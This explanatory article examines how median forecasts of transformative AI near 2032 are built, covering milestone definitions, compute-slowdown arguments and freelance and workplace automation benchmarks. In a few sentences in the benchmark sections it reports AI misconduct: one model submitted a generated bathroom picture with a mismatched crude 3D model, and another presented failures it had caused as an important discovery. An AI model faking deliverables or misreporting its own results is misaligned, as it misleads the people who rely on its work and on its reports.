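# Median forecasts of transformative AI around 2032 and how they are made

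## What does a median timeline measure?

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a named milestone, usually a large one such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across cognitive work. Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Academics, forecasting sites, company heads and independent researchers publish these estimates, and other people use them to plan careers, research and policy.

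In mid-2025 several people who follow the field closely, including Ryan Greenblatt of the safety research organisation Redwood Research and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, gave median forecasts of around 2032 for transformative AI. They thought it was as likely as not to arrive by then, not that anything in particular would happen that year. Forecasters have revised such dates several times since, so 2032 reflects what these people thought in 2025.

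### The curve behind the year

A full timeline is a probability distribution over the dates when the milestone might arrive, perhaps with some probability reserved for "never". The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived.

Suppose a hypothetical forecaster in mid-2025 believes that the wait for a milestone follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 7 years and a sigma of 1. This means that the natural logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve centred on ln 7, with a standard deviation of 1. A wait 2.7 times longer than seven years would therefore surprise the forecaster about as much as one 2.7 times shorter. A lognormal is a sensible first guess for a waiting time because a wait can't be negative, and because someone who overestimates the speed of progress by a factor of two will wait twice as long as predicted, whether the prediction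 was short or long.

The most likely date is about 2.6 years after the start (7 × e^(−1)), and the mean is about 11.5 years after it (7 × e^(1/2)).

| Point on the illustrative curve | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | mid-2027 | 10% |
| Likeliest date | early 2028 | 16% |
| 25th percentile | early 2029 | 25% |
| Median | mid-2032 | 50% |
| Mean | early 2037 | 69% |
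| 75th percentile | early 2039 | 75% |
| 90th percentile | late 2050 | 90% |

This person would report a median of 2032 but gives the year 2032 itself only about a 6% chance. The most likely single year is 2028, at about 9%. The mean falls well after the median because a few very long waits raise the average. The middle half of the probability runs from about 2029 to 2039.

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called AGI timelines "very lognormal", with the yearly chance of AGI high this decade and much lower afterward.

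Real curves have the same lopsided shape. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces a curve by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting early dates. It shows when Kokotajlo expects AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divides the curve by American presidential term, with 28% of the probability in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who heard only "2030" would prepare for the next term and ignore the other 65% of the probability.

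The gap between peak and median has already caused confusion. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander had explained this at the launch in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 while the team was working, that other members had medians as late as the early 2030s, and that readers might think of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

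Two people with the same median can hold quite different views. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance of fully automated coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two points fall almost exactly on the illustrative curve above. His 90% date is 34 years later than the curve's, so he thought a very slow future much more likely than the imaginary forecaster does. For this kind of reason, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against reducing a forecast to its 50% year and recommends giving two points on the distribution, such as the 20% and 80% dates. Ord is more concerned with how listeners interpret a forecast, because most people take a named year as the moment when they may start to complain that the thing hasn't happened.

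### Which event is the date for?

A median date means little unless the forecaster defines the event being forecast. The term "AGI" is too imprecise for this. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". At the start of 2026, people were already arguing over whether an existing model met that definition. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, has largely replaced the term with narrower milestones.

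The earliest of these is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The next stage is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can code and also has research taste, meaning skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a company at this stage as one that would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers but no AI.

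Both tests compare AI working alone with people working alone. A company could pass the AC threshold and still keep its engineers, because engineers working with AI might outperform either alone.

Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI can continue AI research and development without human labour. Definitions can differ on how well it must do so, and Cotra names three thresholds in a second Planned Obsolescence essay. AI reaches adequacy when it can make any progress without humans. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow the work more than losing the humans would. It reaches supremacy when removing the humans would raise output, as it would in chess, where a human partner makes a computer play worse. Cotra's own definition of full automation is a little above parity. It requires that if the leading AI company fired all its technical staff, its progress on relevant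 benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a figure Cotra acknowledges is arbitrary. The AI Futures Project treats a SAR as already sufficient for full automation, so the two milestones are close together, and which comes first depends on their exact definitions.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is a much broader milestone, because it is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and so could do all white-collar work. Under the AI Futures Project's working test, a system placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, since there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half the country's AI computing power.

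All four of these milestones concern capability, or what AI could do if it were put to use. TED-AI could exist for some time before any accountant lost a job to it. Transformative AI, at the end of the list, concerns effects, so firms, customers and regulators have to act before its date arrives. Some definitions include both. Ord, in the Forethought essay, would count AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, which is a capability, but also AI that has left half of all people permanently unemployable or doubled the global rate of technological progress, which are effects.

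The delay between capability and effect can matter as much as the capability date. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten considered two forecasts while negotiating the terms of a bet. One was a 25% chance by 2027 of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the other was an estimate of the "diffusion gap", the time such AI would take to spread through workplaces. One reader multiplied the two and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI will have replaced half of knowledge-work positions by 2030. This calculation is too simple because it leaves out the possibility that the AI arrives in 2028 and employers adopt it within two years. Still, a person can consistently think that the technology is fairly close and that mass replacement by 2030 is unlikely.

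Small changes in wording can also shift a forecast date substantially. Cotra thinks that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a new definition can easily double or triple the median wait. In one 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that occupations are just bundles of tasks, and suggests that respondents may have had in mind jobs such as the priesthood, or may not have thought very carefully. Collections of forecasts have the same problem. Epoch AI, a research institute, once put ten forecasts in one table, with medians from 2039 to beyond the year 3000, and warned that they did not all define the event the same way.

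### When different years agree and equal years don't

One forecaster can give different years for different events. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt put full automation of AI research at around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats all humans on the job at around 2033. Someone who saw these figures in separate articles might mistake them for the views of an optimist and a sceptic.

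Forecasts can also share a date but refer to different milestones. In February 2026, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2033, the same year Greenblatt gives for automated research. But Metaculus's definition of AGI includes general robotic abilities, which automated research doesn't need, and leaves out the ability to carry out long projects independently. 80,000 Hours points out that a system could meet this definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Someone who accepts the Metaculus date could easily think Greenblatt's is a decade too early.

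The gap between two medians can differ from the typical time between the two milestones, and Greenblatt warned in the same interview against using one to estimate the other. The two medians are two or three years apart, yet Greenblatt expects that once AI has fully automated AI research, the stronger milestone will probably follow within a year. An invented example with five equally likely futures shows how both can be true. Automated research arrives in 2028, 2029, 2031, 2035 or 2045, and the stronger milestone follows one year later in every case except the middle one, where it follows two years later, in 2033. The medians are then 2031 and 2033, two years apart, although the typical gap is one year.

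### Medians with an "if" attached

Many published medians depend on a condition that forecasters don't always state. One common condition is that the milestone arrives at all. Suppose the illustrative forecaster adds a one-in-five chance of "never" and keeps the lognormal curve for the remaining four-fifths. Mid-2032 is then the median *if* the milestone ever arrives, but the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until early 2035. The mean is no longer finite, because the average now includes an infinite wait. The median stays finite as long as "never" is less than 50% likely, which is a practical reason to prefer it.

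If the milestone hasn't arrived by December 2026, the forecaster must remove the roughly 6% of probability assigned to earlier dates. This moves the median to about the start of 2033, even if the forecaster has learned nothing else.

Another condition is whether people choose to slow AI down. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that it had not been clear on whether its dates allowed for a slowdown by governments or companies. Its documentation implied that they did, while some of its forecasters had assumed the opposite. Its forecasts since then have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately and substantially slowed development, and in the same post they called for a pause. These positions are consistent because the forecast assumes no such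 slowdown. Someone who gives a 60% chance of arrival by a certain date without a slowdown, and a 50% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, should give an overall chance of 30%.

### What forecasters measure

Forecasters need trackable quantities to connect present-day systems with any of these milestones. One is a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The evaluation organisation METR publishes the best-known figures, mostly for software tasks.

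In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a person or program scores them, and the training makes the successful kind more likely. This works especially well where a computer can check the result. The podcast host Rob Wiblin gives this as a main reason AI is good at coding, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026).

Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If researchers find a way to reach the same ability with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The concept depends on an agreed measure of "the same ability". The AI Futures Project, whose model relies on effective compute, doubts that one number for training compute can still account for what makes a system capable.

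## Why did some researchers settle on about 2032?

Patel and Greenblatt gave their 2032 dates in the same exchange in June 2025. Patel had written an essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast website explaining why he expected AGI later than some of his guests did, and Greenblatt replied beneath it.

### Two bets and a reply

Patel said he would bet at even odds on two predictions. The first was that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including finding receipts on various websites, emailing people for missing invoices, filling in the form and sending it to the tax authority. The second was that by 2032 AI could learn any white-collar job while doing it, as easily and quickly as a person does. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor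 would.

The 2032 bet is about capability, so Patel would win it if such an AI existed, even if hardly any firm used one. He did expect dramatic effects to follow, because copies of the AI working in different jobs could pool what they learned, but the bet doesn't depend on them.

Greenblatt replied that he too had "roughly 2032 medians to things going crazy". That phrase is too vague to test. It could refer to AI that does research without people, an economy growing at an unheard-of rate, or mass layoffs. These might come years apart, so he and Patel may not have been forecasting the same event. Greenblatt agreed with Patel that mass automation of office work would need further progress, though he disputed part of the argument about learning.

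In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in July 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate roughly a whole AI company within four years, and 50% within eight, whether or not anyone fully used that capability. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that at the start of 2025 he had given full automation of AI research a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033, which puts the median at the very end of 2032. By August he had lowered these chances to 15% and 45%, because the unusually fast progress he had thought plausible for 2025 hadn't happened.

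### Where the years came from

Patel based his 2028 date on the four years OpenAI took to get from GPT-2, its 2019 model, to GPT-4. He judged that AI for operating a computer was about as good in mid-2025 as AI for language had been with GPT-2, and that doing the taxes would take the equivalent of GPT-4. Four years from June 2025 is mid-2029, so his date implies slightly faster progress than OpenAI made with language.

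Patel had reasons to expect slower progress. Developers have no huge archive of recorded computer use to train on, as they had for text, and an AI may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job correctly. Even simple-looking ideas take time to develop. By his count, two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, the OpenAI model trained to reason on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. But the underlying models were already fairly smart, and the field had far more researchers and compute than in 2019. Patel thought these advantages might offset the obstacles. Two Anthropic researchers he had interviewed, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, were more optimistic and expected AI to be able to do someone's taxes by the end of 2026.

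He could not base the 2032 bet on an earlier jump, because he saw no obvious way to make existing models learn continuously. He relied instead on how much can happen in seven years. In the seven years since GPT-1, the field had progressed to models that could write a working application from a vague description. He thought it plausible that researchers would find a way to make models learn continuously in another seven. This is a reason to take 2032 seriously, but it would support 2030 or 2035 almost as well.

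Greenblatt's date has more parts. He told 80,000 Hours that a naive starting point is to look at how far AI has come in four years and project a similar distance forward. In his August post he divided the route into stages:

| Stage | Greenblatt's estimate | Running date |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes month-long software tasks 80% of the time | about 4 years away on trend | mid-2029 |
| AI fully automates research engineering | about 2 years more | mid-2031 |
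| AI fully automates AI research | 3 to 18 months more | late 2031 to early 2033 |

The running dates simply add up the stages, which tends to give dates that are too early because a stage can overrun by far more than it can finish ahead of schedule. His actual median in August was somewhat after the start of 2033. Still, the table shows that a date in the early 2030s requires the existing trend to last four more years, followed by a few more years for the work that the trend doesn't measure. AI progress doesn't have to speed up dramatically before the end of the decade.

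### Lifland nearby, Kokotajlo earlier

Eli Lifland's median for AGI was also close to 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists it as 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 in July 2025. In April, his team's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an earlier version of the Automated Coder milestone. Lifland set his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030 because he thought the models might be missing something, and added a year to get to AGI. His mid-2032 median for fully automated coding came later, in the AI Futures Model of December 2025. By then his median for AGI, a harder milestone, was around the start of 2035.

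Daniel Kokotajlo's median in June 2025 was 2028. Replying to Patel, he said they barely disagreed about the near future, since he expected a superhuman coder in early 2028 and thought this roughly matched the tax bet. They disagreed more about learning, which Kokotajlo expected by the end of 2028, about four years before Patel did. He argued that AI able to do all the coding would speed up the search for better algorithms, so an invention that seems due in 2032 would arrive later in 2028.

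Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up research, but by less at first. He gave a 10% or 15% chance that the trend in time horizons would steepen enough to make them grow twice as fast as he expected on the way to month-long tasks. He thought Kokotajlo would put that chance at about 35%. He also thought Kokotajlo was underestimating the length of the two-year stage in the middle of the table. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 that August, after talking with Greenblatt.

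### Why the chances fall after about 2030

Patel expected the yearly chance of AGI to drop after this decade because growth in training compute would slow. Companies had been increasing the compute used to train leading models more than fourfold a year, which multiplies it by over a thousand in five years. He argued that this can't continue past the end of the decade because there won't be enough chips or electricity, or a large enough share of GDP to spend on it. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easier ones.

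In *Slowdown After 2028* (May 2025), Vladimir Nesov estimated what leading AI training systems would cost if they kept growing at their recent pace. He compared the system OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022 with the one planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The newer system has about 160 times the computing power, which is growth of 3.55x a year. Cheaper computation accounts for only about 1.4x a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest. A leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22–28 billion in 2026. At the same pace, it would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably couldn't happen unless AI had become far more capable by then.

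Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as it gets cheaper. In Nesov's figures, the doubling time then goes from under seven months to about two years. Another 2,000-fold increase, like the one between 2022 and 2028, would take until about 2050.

One reader of the essay thought this was too pessimistic. The reader used chip production rather than cost to estimate that compute would still grow 1.56x a year after the slowdown, and suggested that chip designers would cut their profit margins. Nesov answered that removing the margins entirely would save less than three of the 22 years.

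Progress in AI wouldn't slow the moment compute did. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt expected compute growth to slow by around 2029 and AI progress to follow perhaps two or three years later. Companies need time to learn how to use their largest systems well, and for a while they can keep finding better algorithms on the hardware they have. This lag matters a lot for the median. Suppose that in each year from mid-2025 AGI has a 10% chance of arriving if it hasn't already, and that this falls to 3% once progress slows:

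| When progress slows | 50% chance of arrival by | 75% chance of arrival by |
|---|---|---|
| Never | early 2032 | late 2038 |
| Mid-2032 | early 2032 | late 2053 |
| Mid-2030 | end of 2035 | 2058 |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A slowdown in 2032 doesn't change the median but adds 15 years to the 75% date. A slowdown in 2030 also delays the median by four years. So the compute argument can't produce a 2032 median by itself, because someone still has to judge how likely AGI is in each of the fast years. It mainly explains why a person with a 2032 median might expect a very long wait if that year passes without AGI. Patel summed up his view as "this decade or bust", though he admitted he used "bust" because it was catchy. The phrase exaggerates his view, since anyone with a 2032 median puts more than half of the probability after 2030.

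The argument also depends on how much of AI's progress comes from compute. Greenblatt estimated in his May post that training compute would grow about 3.5x a year and that better algorithms would contribute another 4.5x, so effective compute would grow about 16x a year. If compute growth fell to Nesov's 1.4x and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 6.3x a year, or about 2.7 doublings instead of four. That is a noticeable but moderate slowdown. For the yearly chance to drop as sharply as Patel expected, algorithmic progress would have to slow too. It might, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

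*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a larger effect. It combines a model of time horizons with OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. In its scenario, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. The paper calls the scenario primarily illustrative, but a four-year delay at that stage would push Greenblatt's sequence well into the second half of the 2030s.

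### Has compute growth slowed?

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted an earlier slowdown, coming "soon", arguing that larger projects take longer to build and that investors would want to see returns from each step before paying for the next. By November 2026, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown 5x a year since 2020 and costs 3.5x a year, and thought these trends would probably continue through 2030.

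However, an average since 2020 can hide a recent change. In mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a model xAI had released a year earlier. In his August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had used a little over a thousand times as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020. That is growth of a bit more than 3x a year, close to the 3.5x he had predicted. His guess suggests that the biggest training runs have been growing much more slowly than the headline figure of 5x a year.

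Growth in the supply of chips has slowed more clearly. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. They also found hints of a further slowdown, but these weren't statistically significant. The computing power of the largest single data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year, according to Epoch AI. Individual sites can grow faster than the total supply by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

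Companies have also been training their models for longer, which accounts for about a third of compute growth since 2018. Epoch AI expects this to stop helping around 2027, when training runs reach about nine months. Beyond that length, it makes more sense to start a run later with better chips and algorithms.

Manufacturing limits look at least as serious as they did in 2025. Greenblatt estimated then that AI chips used about 15% of chip-making capacity, so their share could double fewer than three times before reaching 100%. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that the number of the most advanced chip-making machines was growing by only 20% a year. If the computing power each machine produces also grew by 20% to 35% a year, supply would grow about 1.4x to 1.6x a year once AI was using all the available capacity. This limit is close to the range that Nesov and his reader argued about, and it would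 apply even if investors had unlimited money.

The financial limit has moved further away, because AI companies are earning much more. Wiblin put the industry's capital spending on AI at about $600 billion for 2026 and expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year. The rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 50% since December 2025, which suggests customers wanted more compute than they could get. In November, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. But Wiblin estimated that the new data centres need to bring in about $600 billion a year to give investors a good return, so revenue still has to grow a lot.

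If revenue falls short, investors could stop paying for larger systems well before chips or electricity run out. The slowdown could then begin before 2029, and the table of arrival dates above shows how much an early slowdown can delay the median. Anthropic, at least, had not cut back by the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

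## Could existing AI automate most white-collar work without further progress?

Patel's 2032 bet assumes that AI needs a major new ability before it can replace office workers. Two guests on his Dwarkesh Podcast disputed this assumption in 2025. Trenton Bricken, building on a point by his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas, argued that AI would take over white-collar tasks within five years even if progress "totally stalls" and models remained uneven and lacked general intelligence. He reasoned that these tasks are very valuable and that it is "sufficiently easy to collect data on" them.

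If Bricken is right, the date of AGI matters less to office workers, because AI could transform their work by about 2030 without it.

Patel estimated that if progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast, and he rated language models "5/10" at jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post. Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus could rewrite a transcript, but he still paid a person to do it because he couldn't teach the model his preferences over time.

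Greenblatt also doubted that mass automation would come without further progress, but for a different reason. He thought for most useful tasks, AI had more basic problems than failing to learn on the job. In software engineering, AI working alone couldn't match a person given three hours, usually because it got confused or was bad at working independently.

The two sides were partly forecasting different things. Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about employment, and Patel agreed that AI would automate many tasks. Patel's estimate also allows for large job losses, since it would still be correct if a fifth of white-collar jobs disappeared.

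### What can still improve during a stall?

The answer depends heavily on what counts as further progress. Even if nobody invents a better way to train AI, companies can still build better tools for existing models, train those models on examples from particular jobs, and use them in more places.

| What stops improving | What can still improve | What AI could probably automate |
|---|---|---|
| Models and the software around them | Adoption, supply of chips | Drafts and routine subtasks |
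| Models only | Software tools, automatic checking, adoption | Some whole projects, mostly of kinds that models nearly manage already |
| General training methods | Training on each job, software tools, adoption | Perhaps most tasks, if developers can score the work reliably |

Under the strictest reading, only adoption continues. Over five years, firms would have time to reorganise and more chips to run AI on. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of AI chips to run agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. But Patel argued that the difficulty of getting humanlike labour out of the models, rather than stodgy management, had kept large companies from transforming their work. If so, waiting wouldn't help much, because more chips would let firms run more copies of a model but wouldn't correct the mistakes it makes.

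Better software can help even when the model doesn't change. Greenblatt thought a fairly simple round of extra training, which the AI could run itself, would probably solve the exact podcasting problems Patel described, but AI companies hadn't turned this into an easy-to-use feature. Models can therefore have useful abilities that customers don't get for some time, and firms could keep finding these abilities after progress stopped.

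Bricken's version allows more than this, because he expected companies to collect data on each kind of job and train models on it. Companies could probably afford to buy the examples. Freelance projects in a benchmark described below cost $633 on average. At that price, ten thousand finished projects in each of the 64 categories on the freelance marketplace Upwork would cost about $405 million. Ten thousand is an arbitrary number, but the total is about 4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

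To show how much the missing archive of computer use matters, Patel quoted the company Mechanize, which argued that training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980 would have failed no matter how much compute its developers used. But he doubted that data would be enough, because he thought that even with more of it, AI would do many subtasks fairly well but still be unable to build up the context that an employee has.

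Developers also can't tell from examples of good work whether a model's own attempt is good. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and most office work has no automatic test like running a program to see whether it crashes. An AI judge could score attempts cheaply, but the Center for AI Safety has found that such a judge scores work far too highly, as the freelance results below show.

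This version also uses the word "stall" loosely. A company that trained a model on thousands of jobs would end up with a much more capable model, which most people would call progress. Someone who agrees with Greenblatt that mass automation needs further progress could therefore accept much of Bricken's scenario but describe it differently.

### Why a job can survive when AI does most of its tasks

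Most jobs combine tasks that AI can do with others that it can't. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition. But he points out that the definition leaves out most actual jobs, which involve many tasks besides using a computer, often including dealing with other people.

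Suppose a ten-person team spends 80% of its time on tasks AI can do, and checking the AI's work takes a quarter of the time those tasks used to take. The team now needs 20% of its old hours for the remaining tasks and another 20% for checking, so four people can do the work of ten. If customers order the same amount, six people lose their jobs even though AI can't do anybody's whole job. If the work becomes cheaper and customers order two and a half times as much, all ten stay.

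The share of jobs that disappear depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how long its work takes to check, and how much more work customers want at a lower price. Large job losses are possible even if Patel is right that AI can't replace workers because it can't operate as an employee. A firm could give one person the work of several and lay off the others.

### Tests on freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures how often AI can complete a freelance project well enough for a reasonable client to accept it. It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI receives the brief and input files, and three trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The AI passes if most of them think its work meets the brief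 at least as well.

| Model | Pass rate | Approximate number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 version) | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The first two rows are closest to the models Patel and Bricken were arguing about, and they seem to count against Bricken's position. The highest score when the benchmark came out was 2.5%, for an agent called Manus. Evaluators described 46% of the failed projects as poor quality, sometimes "child-like", and 36% as incomplete. Others had broken files or showed a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

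By mid-2026 the best score was more than six times as high. Part of the increase may come from better software and bigger budgets. In the original tests, an AI could spend up to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the three newest models had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the model revised it until the reviewer accepted it or the budget ran out.

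The Center for AI Safety found that the reviewer improved results, so a better set-up can improve the performance of a frozen model. The published scores don't show by how much, because the older models ran without a reviewer. But GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all had one, and their scores still range from 6% to 16%. Fable 5's larger budget complicates the comparison, though the Center gave it more money mainly because it costs more to run. Better models probably account for a large part of the improvement, and a stall in AI progress would have prevented that part.

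Suppose a firm gives the median project to an AI first and has a professional do it from scratch if the AI fails. With GPT-5's pass rate, this saves working time only if checking the result takes less than about 12 minutes. With Fable 5's, checking can take up to 1 hour 49 minutes. Even if checking took no time, the firm would save only 16% of its hours with Fable 5. It could save more if professionals were able to repair failed attempts rather than starting again.

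Checking is also hard to automate. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators' overall pass rate for older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overstated the new ones' pass rates. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted it with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and AI is still weak at operating the software needed to do that.

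This is a problem for Bricken's plan because a developer who used such a judge to train a model on freelance work would reward fakes along with good projects. The developer could pay people to score the attempts instead, but this would be slow and cost far more than buying a set of finished examples.

The Remote Labor Index covers only part of white-collar work. Because it leaves out projects that involve talking to clients, it probably overstates how well AI would do in an ordinary job. It probably understates how well AI would do at reports and spreadsheets, since many of its projects are visual or multimedia. AI's early successes included writing reports and retrieving data, as well as making sound effects and logos.

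Scores on other professional tests vary widely. The *APEX Benchmarks*, which the company Mercor builds with experts it hires, include multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models on especially difficult work in areas such as chip design, finance and biology, and the best model scored 12%. (This Patel is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the podcast host.) Neither score measures the share of office work that AI can do, because each depends on which tasks the test makers chose.

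Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, Mercor's agent test and a similar benchmark, GDPval. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on all three rise. But they argue that an AI could score highly and still be unable to do a whole digital job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

### When Epoch AI tried to automate itself

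To test AI on something closer to a real job, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave it a few of his own tasks in early 2026 for *How close is AI to taking my job*. The AI failed all of them, although Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

A larger test followed in October, with 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

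Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the criteria it met may have been the easy ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Someone who didn't already know how to run the experiment could easily have believed it.

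Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none of the six met the employee standard. Two of the six have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, so even the models with the best benchmark results weren't good enough to take over the work.

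Mantell and Stewart report that in the October round, the leading models did best at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and fell short when they had to design informative experiments or interpret results. Hong and colleagues describe a graphic design task in which Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a human designer made a clean, simple chart. These are only a few tasks at one small research organisation, and a company with more routine work might be able to hand over much more to AI.

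The 65% from October and the 16% on the Remote Labor Index differ partly because they are scored differently. Epoch AI gives partial credit, while the Remote Labor Index marks each freelance project as a pass or a fail. Hong and colleagues write that if a person had submitted the October work, Epoch AI would have rejected every piece or asked for revisions.

Epoch AI now uses AI for some of its basic chart-making, a task it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. This doesn't seem to have reduced its need for people. The newsletter that announced the October results also advertised openings in research, design, product and media.

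### Do abilities arrive suddenly or gradually?

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study, examines whether AI's ability to do jobs grows in sudden surges or gradually. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) says the concern about sudden surges came partly from METR's evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. If this happened across the economy, workers could have very little warning.

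The two patterns differ in how AI's success rate changes with the length of a task. In a "crashing wave", AI succeeds at nearly all tasks up to a certain length and fails at nearly all longer ones. As AI improves, that cutoff moves to longer tasks, so each group of tasks goes from safe to automated quite suddenly. In a "rising tide", the success rate falls much more gradually as tasks get longer, and progress raises it for short and long tasks together.

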